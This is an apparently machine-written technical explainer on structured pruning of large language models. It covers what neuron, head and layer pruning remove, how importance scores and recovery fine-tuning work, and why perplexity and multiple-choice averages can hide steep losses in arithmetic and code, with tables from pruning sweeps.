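# Structured pruning of large language models: uneven damage to perplexity, commonsense, arithmetic and code, and what recovery fine-tuning restores

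## What structured pruning removes and how the damage is measured

Structured pruning shrinks a trained neural network by removing whole neurons, attention heads or layers. The result is an ordinary network with smaller or fewer matrices, and it runs on ordinary software. The idea is older than large language models, the networks that predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It is now applied to them because a model with billions of weights takes a lot of memory to store and is slow to run.

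The main alternative, unstructured pruning, sets individual weights to zero but leaves the network's shape unchanged, so it rarely makes the model faster. According to *From LLMs to LRMs* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), graphics processors typically need more than 90% of the weights to be zero before they gain speed, but language models usually collapse once the share passes 50%. Structured pruning can speed up a model with far fewer weights removed. In *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023), cutting 20% of the parameters from LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, reduced the running time on the paper's test from 69 to 59 seconds and memory use by about a fifth.

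Structured pruning damages some abilities more than others. A pruned model can still predict text tolerably and pick the right answer from a list, but fail at grade-school arithmetic or at writing a working program. Understanding this difference requires some knowledge of what pruning removes and what each score measures.

### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries. Layer $l$ computes a correction $f_l(x_l)$ from the vector $x_l$ and adds it to the vector: $x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$. This running total is called the residual stream. Removing a layer removes its correction, so the vector passes to the next layer unchanged and the model can still run.

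A layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the feed-forward block of a Llama-style model as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ works as a soft switch, passing large positive numbers and nearly blocking large negative ones. Write $g_j$ and $u_j$ for the $j$-th rows of the gate and up matrices and $d_j$ for the $j$-th column of the down matrix. The block is then a plain sum:

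$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x)\,d_j.$$

Each term is one neuron. The two rows set how strongly the neuron responds to a given vector, and the column is the direction it adds to the residual stream. Only term $j$ uses these weights, so pruning it deletes one row of the gate matrix, one row of the up matrix and one column of the down matrix. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) describes this slicing. Papers that write the vector to the left of the matrix, such as *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization* (2026), swap "row" and "column", but the weights are the same.

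Coupled strips have to be removed together. If the gate matrix loses row 7 and the down matrix loses column 12, the signal of one neuron flows out through the column of another. When Ma and colleagues ranked and cut each matrix separately, LLaMA-7B's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose to 68,378, compared with 19 when they cut the coupled strips together. After fine-tuning, the perplexity of the separately cut model was still above 13,000.

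An attention head computes a query for the current token and compares it with the keys of that token and the earlier ones. It then sums the tokens' values, weighted by the strength of each match, and adds the result to the residual stream through the output matrix. In the original design, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Under grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (2023) introduced, several query heads share one key head and one value head (together called a key-value head), which saves memory while the model generates text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer for the 8B model, so four query heads share each key-value head. Removing a key-value head alone would leave its four query heads with no keys to match against. *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) therefore removes a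 key-value head and all its query heads as one unit.

Width pruning removes neurons or attention heads, or shrinks the residual stream. Shrinking the residual stream changes every matrix in the model. Depth pruning removes layers.

### What "25% pruned" can mean

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each. Its configuration file on Hugging Face also lists attention heads of size 128, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and separate matrices for turning tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. The feed-forward blocks have 5.64 billion parameters, attention has 1.34 billion, and the two vocabulary matrices have 1.05 billion, for a total of 8.03 billion.

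One neuron is 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. A quarter of the neurons is 3,584 per layer, or 114,688 across the model, and they hold 1.41 billion weights. So a model that has lost 25% of its neurons has lost 17.5% of its parameters. A quarter of something else gives a different number:

| A quarter of the... | Units removed | Parameters removed | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| neurons | 3,584 of 14,336 in every layer | 1.41 billion | 17.5% |
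| layers | 8 of 32 | 1.74 billion | 21.7% |
| key-value heads, with their query heads | 2 of 8 in every layer | 0.34 billion | 4.2% |

Papers use all of these counts. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* removes 5% to 35% of neurons, which on Llama 3.1 8B would be 3.5% to 24.6% of parameters. Ma and colleagues report the share of parameters removed. Because they leave the first and last few layers intact, they cut 25% of the units in layers 5 to 30 to remove 20% of the parameters. The percentage also depends on whether the total includes the two vocabulary matrices, which *Týr-the-Pruner* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) leaves untouched, as does most neuron and head pruning. Measured against the layers alone, removing the quarter of neurons above is a 20.2% cut.

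Two methods "at 20%" may have removed quite different amounts of the model, so comparing results across papers requires converting the percentages to the same basis first.

### From calibration text to a smaller model

Researchers usually start by running a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to find out which units matter. The size of this sample varies widely. Ma and colleagues used ten passages of 128 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of free books. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) used 1,024 samples in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, and Li and colleagues used about 4 million tokens.

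Next comes an importance score for every unit. Ideally one would delete each unit in turn and measure how much the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the calibration text rises, but with 458,752 neurons that is hopeless. The standard shortcut is a Taylor expansion. Take a single weight $w$ and ask what happens to the loss at $w = 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(0) = \mathcal{L}(w) - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,w + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial w^2}\,w^2 - \dots$$

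Keep only the first-order term, and the size of the change is about $\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,w\right|$, the gradient times the weight. Adding this up over all the weights that must go together gives the score of the group $\mathcal{G}$:

$$I_{\mathcal{G}} = \sum_{k\in\mathcal{G}} \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k}\,w_k\right|.$$

For a neuron of Llama 3.1 8B, the sum has 12,288 terms. A single backward pass, the step that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient of every weight in the model.

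Older pruning work dropped the first-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss because the gradient is close to zero on data a model has finished training on. Ma and colleagues point out that the calibration text is not the training data, so the gradient does not vanish and the first-order term, which takes little compute to calculate, is informative. In their tests, adding an approximate second-order term made almost no difference.

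The score is still crude. It uses the slope at $w$ to estimate the effect of setting a weight to zero, and it treats each weight as if the others stayed in place, although pruning removes thousands of units together. Taking absolute values also stops opposite effects within a group from cancelling. The score does work better than choosing units at random or by weight size. With 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters removed and no fine-tuning, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 19.1 with the Taylor score, 27.5 with random removal, and 582 with removal of the units with the smallest weights.

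Another limitation is that the formula uses the loss on the calibration text, so a unit that matters for long division but not for ten passages from books will get a low score.

Two other scores are common. Activation-based scores, such as the one Muralidharan and colleagues use, rank a neuron or head by how large its output is over the calibration text, and need no gradients. For whole layers, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, proposed Block Influence, one minus the average cosine similarity between the vector entering a layer and the vector leaving it:

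$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_l\cdot x_{l+1}}{\|x_l\|\,\|x_{l+1}\|}\right].$$

A layer that barely turns the vector gets a score near zero and goes first.

The program ranks the units, usually within each layer so that all pruned layers keep the same width. It then deletes the lowest-ranked units from the matrices and saves what is left.

The last step is recovery fine-tuning, which is further training to repair the damage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts with written answers, and the loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each next token of the answer. Training can update every weight, but many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices whose product $PQ$ is added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank of 8 that Ma and colleagues chose, LoRA trains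 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, $PQ$ is merged into $W$, so the model is no larger than before.

In distillation, the pruned model (the student) instead learns to match a teacher model's whole probability distribution over the next token in the same text, so it also learns which other tokens were plausible. The teacher is usually the original, unpruned model, but Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, repaired pruned Llama models with a larger teacher from Google's Gemma family.

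### Perplexity, multiple choice and free generation

Perplexity is the cheapest measure. The model reads a real text and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and for $N$ tokens the score is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.4 for the unpruned Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was 1/6.4, or about 16%. Perplexity is usually measured on the test set of WikiText-2, about 245,000 words of Wikipedia articles, and on samples from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages.

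Perplexity is hard to compare between models, partly because their tokenizers split text into tokens differently. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on English text, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the two models' per-token perplexities are not on the same scale. Perplexity also depends on how much context the model gets. The safe comparison is between the same model's perplexity before and after pruning, as reported in one paper.

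Most pruning papers also use seven multiple-choice tests, together called the commonsense tasks. The evaluation program appends each candidate answer to the question and picks the one the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't write anything. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains the two versions of accuracy that its widely used test software reports. Plain accuracy ("acc") adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and normalized accuracy ("acc_norm") divides that sum by the answer's length in bytes. The two can select different answers. If a 10-byte answer scores −6 and a 30-byte answer scores −12, the first wins under plain accuracy, but the second wins under normalized accuracy, at −0.4 per byte against −0.6. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that plain accuracy tends to penalize long answers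 and that normalizing often over-corrects. Ding and colleagues use plain accuracy for three of the seven tasks and normalized accuracy for the other four, so a single average can mix the two.

The remaining tests require free generation, in which the model writes an answer token by token and a program checks it. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the program compares the final number with the correct one. For HumanEval and MBPP, it runs the model's Python code against a set of tests. Papers report code results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers passes. If $c$ of $n$ samples for a problem pass, the estimate is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which for $k=1$ is $c/n$. Muralidharan and colleagues drew 20 samples per HumanEval problem. IFEval gives instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, and counts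 how many the model follows.

| Benchmark | Task | Items | Guessing earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes-or-no question about a passage | 3,270 | 50% (always "yes": 62%) |
| PIQA | which of two ways of doing an everyday task works | 1,838 | 50% |
| HellaSwag | which of four endings continues a description | 10,042 | 25% |
| WinoGrande | which of two candidates fills a blank | 1,267 | 50% |
| ARC-Easy | school science questions, mostly with four options | 2,376 | about 25% |
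| ARC-Challenge | harder questions of the same kind | 1,172 | about 25% |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science, four options | 500 | 25% |
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | 1,319 | near 0 |
| HumanEval | complete a Python function from its description | 164 | near 0 |
| MBPP | write a short Python program | 500 | near 0 |
| IFEval | obey checkable instructions | 541 | above 0, since some hold by accident |

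The sizes of the multiple-choice sets come from *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025), except WinoGrande's, which comes from *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The seven-task average gives every task the same weight, so one OpenBookQA question affects it as much as twenty HellaSwag questions. On HumanEval, each problem counts for 0.6 points, so a two-point gain reported from a single run amounts to only about three more problems solved.

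### What LLM-Pruner measured

Most of this routine goes back to LLM-Pruner, which its paper presents as the first known framework for structured pruning of large language models. It grouped coupled weights automatically, scored the groups using ten passages, removed the lowest-scoring groups, and then ran LoRA for two epochs on about 50,000 instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset. The whole process took about three hours on one graphics card, which was attractive because earlier methods for much smaller language models had needed days of retraining.

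The stated aim of LLM-Pruner was to preserve the original model's "multi-task solving and language generation ability", which was measured by perplexity on two texts and accuracy on the seven commonsense tasks. Removing 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters using the first-order score raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 12.6 to 19.1 and lowered the seven-task average from 63.3 to 56.7. Recovery fine-tuning brought them to 17.6 and 59.2. The often-quoted result that the pruned model keeps 95% of its performance is the best variant's average of 60.1 divided by the original 63.3, a ratio called retention. With 50% of parameters removed, the method performed very poorly, with a perplexity of 112 before recovery and 38 after it.

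A second recovery run, on 2.59 million samples, raised the average score to 62.4, almost level with the unpruned model. BoolQ rose to 76.6, above the unpruned model's 73.2, but HellaSwag fell to 66.6, below both its score after the short recovery and the unpruned model's 73.0. The extra training seems more likely to have taught the model some tasks than to have restored what pruning removed.

Ma and colleagues did not test arithmetic, code or instruction following. They judged the quality of generated text by perplexity and some printed samples, and mentioned in passing that longer outputs sometimes became meaningless or repetitive. The omission was forgivable in 2023, because models of that size could do little arithmetic even before pruning. Muralidharan and colleagues measured Llama 2 7B, the successor to the model Ma and colleagues pruned, at 14% on GSM8K and 12% on HumanEval. Llama 3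 8B, released a year later, scored 50% and 28% in the same table.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports generative tasks separately, and Ding and colleagues and Salim and colleagues also test generation. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues (2026) and Li and colleagues still base their main results on perplexity and multiple choice, although the earlier reason for doing so no longer holds. Li and colleagues' headline result is that Llama 3.1 70B keeps 97% of its performance after losing half its parameters, but that figure is an average over tasks that never require the model to write a sentence.

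## Why the same damage moves each score by a different amount

An average such as that 97% can stay high while a model's written answers get much worse, partly because perplexity, multiple-choice accuracy and free generation turn the same token probabilities into scores by different rules. Perplexity averages over every token of a text. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which of a few supplied answers ranks highest. In free generation, one wrong digit or variable name can make the whole answer wrong. The scores would therefore fall at different rates even if pruning hurt every ability equally.

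### Averaging over every token

If pruning changes the probability of the correct token at position $t$ from $p_t$ to $q_t$, it multiplies perplexity by

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{pruned}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{original}}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}\right).$$

Suppose pruning leaves the probabilities of 95% of the tokens unchanged and lowers those of the other 5% from 0.995 to 0.90. The negative log-probability of each affected token rises by log(0.995/0.90) ≈ 0.100, so the average over all tokens rises by 0.005 and perplexity rises by 0.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text, perplexity would rise from 6.40 to 6.43.

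Suppose an answer is right only if the model gets 20 of the affected tokens right in a row. If the model samples each token according to its probabilities, a drop in each correct token's probability from 0.995 to 0.90 lowers the chance of getting all 20 right from 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90 to 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

| Probability of each decisive token | Rise in perplexity | 5 right in a row | 20 right in a row | Expected wrong tokens in 20 |
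|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | none | 98% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.98 | 0.08% | 90% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.2% | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1.1% | 33% | 1% | 4 |

The example depends heavily on which tokens the damage affects. If the same 0.5% rise came from a small loss on every token, the chance of 20 in a row would fall only from 0.90 to 0.82.

Perplexity can also make the damage look worse than it is. Ma and colleagues' 20% cut of LLaMA-7B raised perplexity by about half, or 0.42 nats per token. If that increase were the same on every token, any 20-token answer would become about 4,000 times less likely, and the model could hardly write a working program. Yet Ding and colleagues report that a newer model, pruned by 20% with the same method and then given recovery training, still solved 57% of HumanEval problems within ten attempts. Much of the rise in perplexity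 probably comes from tokens where several choices would do, such as "big" or "large".

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of the averaging problem for the task of copying a string of bits. In most current transformers, two very long inputs that differ in one bit and end in the same symbol produce nearly identical output probabilities. A model that confidently copies one long string will therefore write the same string after a bit of the input changes. The copy is then wrong at one of $N$ positions, and that position's contribution to the average penalty approaches zero as $N$ grows. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of 0.001 raises perplexity by only 0.7%.

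Averaging is not the only difficulty, because perplexity mixes up how often a model is right with how confident it is. Veličković and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer probability $1-\gamma$. Its log-perplexity is

$$-a\log(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\log\gamma.$$

Damage can lower an overconfident model's perplexity, even as it reduces accuracy, by making the model less confident. On a two-way choice, a model that is right 85% of the time with 99.9% confidence has an average log loss of 1.04 nats, compared with 0.67 for a model that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence (lower is better).

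In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 256 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through eight of them plus one that is always on. Jha deleted half of the 256 at random. Perplexity on code improved from 5.38 to 4.82, but the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, fell from 89% to 31%. Jha's explanation is that a perplexity test supplies the correct text at every step, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. When the pruned model generated its own text, it fell into repetition.

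That explains why perplexity didn't rise, but not why it improved. One possible reason is that pruning made the model less overconfident. Pruning doesn't always improve perplexity, though. When Jha removed half the experts of a Gemma model at random, perplexity on code rose from 12.2 to 33.9 and HumanEval+ fell from 93% to 9%. Text formatting can affect perplexity more than pruning does. Wrapping the same test text in Gemma's chat format raised the unpruned model's perplexity from 12.2 to 171.

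### Twenty tokens in a row

The figure of 0.12 assumes random sampling. Many evaluations, including Jha's, use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A token with a probability of 0.90 is then chosen every time, and the pruned model in the example would get all 20 right. Lower sampling temperatures, which sharpen the distribution before each draw, give results in between. If only one other token is possible and the temperature is 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.90 is drawn 98.8% of the time, and the chance of getting all 20 right is 78%.

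Greedy decoding fails only where another token becomes more probable than the correct one. With a single rival, a drop in the correct token's probability from 0.52 to 0.47 changes the output, while a drop from 0.995 to 0.90 does not, even though both add almost exactly the same amount to log-perplexity. The compounding calculation still works for greedy decoding if the first column of the table is read as the share of decisive tokens at which the correct one ranks first.

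Multiplying the probabilities involves further assumptions, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out: every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate $s$ is then

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $s$ at one half, this gives 138 steps for $p = 0.995$ and fewer than 7 for $p = 0.90$.

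None of these assumptions holds exactly. The probability of success varies from problem to problem, so the simple calculation underestimates how many problems the model solves. If the decisive tokens are certain in half the problems and have a probability of 0.80 in the other half, the average is still 0.90, but the model solves 51% of the problems instead of 12%. There is also more than one way to write a correct solution. On GSM8K, a model may word its reasoning differently, or correct a mistake along the way, and still reach the right number.

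An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, about half the runs would still be error-free after 69 turns, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further, except in models trained to reason at length before answering. A pruned model without such training is worse off continuing from its own flawed working than from the clean text of a perplexity test.

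The length of an answer matters less than the number of decisive tokens in it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, put this into a formula with two error rates:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are hard and consequential and the others are nearly automatic. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text really depend on distant context, and that perplexity on those tokens alone tracks scores on long-context tests closely (a correlation of −0.96), while perplexity on the rest is almost unrelated to them. The formula is a synthesis of other people's results. Nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark, let alone on a pruned model.

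### Ranking a few supplied answers

Multiple-choice scoring depends only on the differences between the options' log-probabilities. Suppose the right answer has a log-probability of −8 and the best wrong answer −12, and pruning moves them to −13 and −15. The right answer has become about 150 times less likely, but it is still the most likely option. The margin has shrunk from 4 to 2, and the prediction changes only when the margin crosses zero. Damage that makes every option less likely by the same factor doesn't change the score.

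Errors also don't build up in multiple-choice scoring. The program feeds in each option whole, so the model computes the probability of the last token given the correct earlier ones. In free generation, the correct token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just three distractors, at each position that determines the answer.

Multiple-choice accuracy reacts slowly to moderate damage. Each question is still scored as right or wrong, so its result flips abruptly, but the average over a thousand questions falls gradually because the margin between the right answer and the closest wrong one differs from question to question.

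### Correcting for guesses

Guessing also yields higher scores on multiple-choice tasks. It averages 35.7% over the seven commonsense tasks and close to zero on GSM8K and HumanEval. A model that could only guess would therefore keep about half of a commonsense average of 74% and almost none of its arithmetic score.

The usual correction subtracts the chance level $c$ from both scores before dividing:

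$$\text{margin kept} = \frac{s_{\text{pruned}}-c}{s_{\text{original}}-c}.$$

The formula above assumes that a test-taker knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. The expected score is then $s=k+(1-k)c$, so $k=(s-c)/(1-c)$. The formula is the ratio of the two values of $k$, before and after pruning.

Ding and colleagues applied LLM-Pruner to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through instruction tuning. The correction makes a large difference to the results, all of which they measured after recovery training:

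| Parameters removed | Seven-task average | Raw retention | Margin above chance kept | HumanEval, pass@10 | HumanEval retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.2 | 100% | 100% | 84.2 | 100% |
| 20% | 62.2 | 84% | 69% | 57.3 | 68% |
| 40% | 50.1 | 68% | 37% | 23.9 | 28% |
| 60% | 41.0 | 55% | 14% | 6.6 | 8% |

With 60% of its parameters removed, the model keeps 55% of its raw commonsense score but only 14% of its margin over guessing. At the 20% cut, commonsense retains much more of its raw score than code does, but the difference disappears after correcting for guessing. This comparison favors code, though, because pass@10 allows ten attempts at each problem.

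Chance levels explain only part of the difference between scores. When Ding and colleagues used ShortGPT to remove 40% of a model's parameters by dropping whole layers, the model kept 53% of its commonsense margin above chance but only 16% of its HumanEval score.

The correction for chance is rough because a badly damaged model doesn't guess evenly. At the 60% cut, LLM-Pruner scored 20.9 on ARC-Challenge, below the 25% expected from random guessing, perhaps because the model systematically favored certain kinds of wrong answer. Its WinoGrande score was 51.4, which on 1,267 questions is statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Nearly all of the remaining margin above chance came from ARC-Easy, PIQA and HellaSwag.

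On BoolQ, 62% of the correct answers are "yes". Four of the nine methods that Ding and colleagues tested scored between 59 and 61 on it at the 60% cut. A model that answers "yes" to nearly every question would score about the same, so a score ten points above the nominal 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the passages. If the floor for BoolQ is 62%, the average floor rises to 37.5% and LLM-Pruner's remaining margin drops from 14% to 10%. The best check would be to measure the share of "yes" answers, because accuracy alone doesn't show it.

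Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a similar correction in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They divided each drop in accuracy by the most that the format could lose, which they call headroom normalization. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B by unstructured pruning and asked it the same questions in different formats. The normalized drop was 0.21 when the model had to write the answer unaided, 0.10 when the prompt listed the right answer among others, and 0.05 under multiple-choice scoring. The formats still differ after this correction, so their different floors cannot be the only cause.

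### Is a sudden collapse real?

A pruned model's arithmetic score can drop from respectable to almost nothing over a small range of pruning ratios. A gradual decline in per-token accuracy can explain this drop without pruning having destroyed a specific mechanism. In the table of decisive tokens, as the probability of getting each token right falls from 0.98 to 0.80, the expected number of wrong tokens rises steadily from 0.4 to 4, while the chance of a perfect answer falls from 67% to 1%.

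Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about models getting bigger. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities that were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs in two ways. As model size increased, performance jumped under exact match but improved smoothly under token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must change to reach the right answer. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

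Small test sets make a collapse look more complete than it is. If a correct answer depends on 20 tokens and the model has a 0.70 probability of getting each one right, it has a 0.08% chance of getting them all right. It would solve an average of 0.13 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so its reported score would usually be zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic scored slightly above chance.

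One reply to this objection is that people need the whole answer to be right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that writes 2724 is one token away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. Similarly, a program with one missing bracket doesn't run. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that token edit distance correlates poorly with exact match, which is probably what people care about. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score may depend on human preferences. For somebody deciding whether to use a pruned model, the collapse is real however the underlying probabilities moved. The objection matters when asking whether something inside the model broke suddenly.

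Evidence also suggests that thresholds are only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams and still found a tipping point when it replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers from different random seeds and scored each answer by the loss on its worst token. This measure has no cut-off, yet the models still fell into separate clusters. Both results concern training, and pruning may behave differently, but worst-token loss would be easy to report for pruned models and would show errors on single tokens that perplexity averages out.

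### What the arithmetic predicts

If scoring rules alone determined the damage to each score, answers that require many exact tokens would fail before short ones, and pass@1 would fall before pass@10. Tasks with many acceptable answers would hold up even when the output is long. Consistent with this, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* found that removing a single layer could wreck GSM8K and HumanEval+ scores while summaries stayed largely stable.

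The same effect should work in reverse during recovery. Raising the probability of each decisive token from 0.90 to 0.95 triples the chance of getting 20 in a row right, from 12% to 36%, but lowers perplexity by less than 0.3%. So a large gain on GSM8K after a little fine-tuning would not by itself show that the model had relearned arithmetic.

The compounding calculation assumes the fall from 0.995 to 0.90 at each token and doesn't explain why pruning should damage digits and brackets more than ordinary words. Compounding also requires more than one step, but *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* reports that removing one layer can make a model fail at simple sums even when the test checks only the first token of the answer.

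## Experiments that prune step by step: which abilities fall first

A pruning sweep removes a growing share of a model's neurons or heads and repeats the same tests after each cut. Without retraining between cuts, the scores show the damage from pruning alone. If long chains of exact tokens fail first, arithmetic and code scores should drop well before multiple-choice scores. They usually do, but the order depends on the model, the text used to guide the pruning and the tests compared.

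### One cut, several tests

The cleanest evidence comes from giving several tests to the same pruned model. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, did this at two pruning ratios while comparing ways to choose attention heads for removal. One of these was Wanda-SP, a common score that multiplies the total size of a unit's weights by the size of the signals reaching them. At a ratio of 12.5%, with no repair afterwards, Wanda-SP had these effects:

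| Model | WikiText-2 perplexity | Eight multiple-choice tasks | TriviaQA | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 → 8.5 | 67.3 → 64.7 | 70.4 → 68.7 | 36.6 → 27.4 | 49.1 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.3 → 18.5 | 64.9 → 61.8 | 44.2 → 40.8 | 75.0 → 49.4 | 86.1 → 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.2 → 13.5 | 64.8 → 59.4 | 60.5 → 57.1 | 34.8 → 17.1 | 39.2 → 2.4 |

The Llama model lost less than three points on the multiple-choice tasks and 69% of its arithmetic score on GSM8K. The gap remains after correcting for guessing, since the model lost only 8% of its margin above chance on the multiple-choice tasks.

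TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, requires the model to write the answer itself. Its scores barely moved, so free generation alone does not cause a collapse. The answers are short, which fits the idea that errors build up over many decisive tokens. HumanEval fits that idea less well, because a Python function needs at least as many exact tokens as a worked sum, but code held up better than arithmetic in all three models, and in Gemma 3 12B as well.

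Pruning can sharply reduce a model's coding ability while barely affecting its multiple-choice accuracy. In *POP*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 7B pruned by 20% with Li and colleagues' Týr-the-Pruner. The pruned model kept 98% of its accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark ARC-Challenge but only 35% of its score on the coding benchmark MBPP.

Arithmetic does not have to fall first. Sok and colleagues' own method removes the heads that spend most of their attention on the first token of the text. At the same 12.5% ratio, it left Llama 3.1 8B with about 90% of its original score on each of GSM8K, HumanEval and TriviaQA. Perplexity rose to 11.2, higher than under Wanda-SP, so choosing by perplexity would have favored the Wanda-SP model, which had lost most of its arithmetic ability. The damage was less even on Qwen3-4B, which dropped to 31.7 on GSM8K and 54.3 on HumanEval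 under the same method.

### Removing neurons from math and code models

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* uses finer pruning steps, seven of about 5% each. It covers the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 Math and Qwen2.5 Coder, which are each trained for one kind of task. The researchers ran 800 prompts from the target task, 800 from a reading-comprehension set and 800 everyday conversations through each model, and recorded how active each neuron was. They then removed the neurons whose activity was least specific to the target task, taking the same share from every layer and leaving attention unpruned. At the heaviest pruning level, the 7B models used 26% less memory.

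The math models were tested on GSM8K and the code models on HumanEval, in a single run with greedy decoding. The table gives accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the share of outputs that looped or never ended.

| Neurons removed | Math 7B | Math 1.5B | Code 7B | Code 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.5 (0.5) | 84.0 (0.9) | 85.4 (0) | 62.8 (0) |
| 5% | 93.3 (0.7) | 82.5 (1.2) | 81.7 (0) | 47.6 (0) |
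| 10% | 92.2 (2.4) | 82.1 (1.4) | 79.3 (2.0) | 45.1 (2.5) |
| 15% | 89.2 (16.9) | 76.5 (4.4) | 74.4 (1.5) | 38.4 (7.5) |
| 20% | 85.7 (27.5) | 68.9 (5.6) | 65.9 (6.0) | 32.9 (18.0) |
| 25% | 82.9 (45.7) | 63.0 (10.6) | 59.8 (7.5) | 22.0 (52.5) |
| 30% | 68.7 (99.7) | 47.4 (28.1) | 51.2 (11.5) | 19.5 (54.0) |
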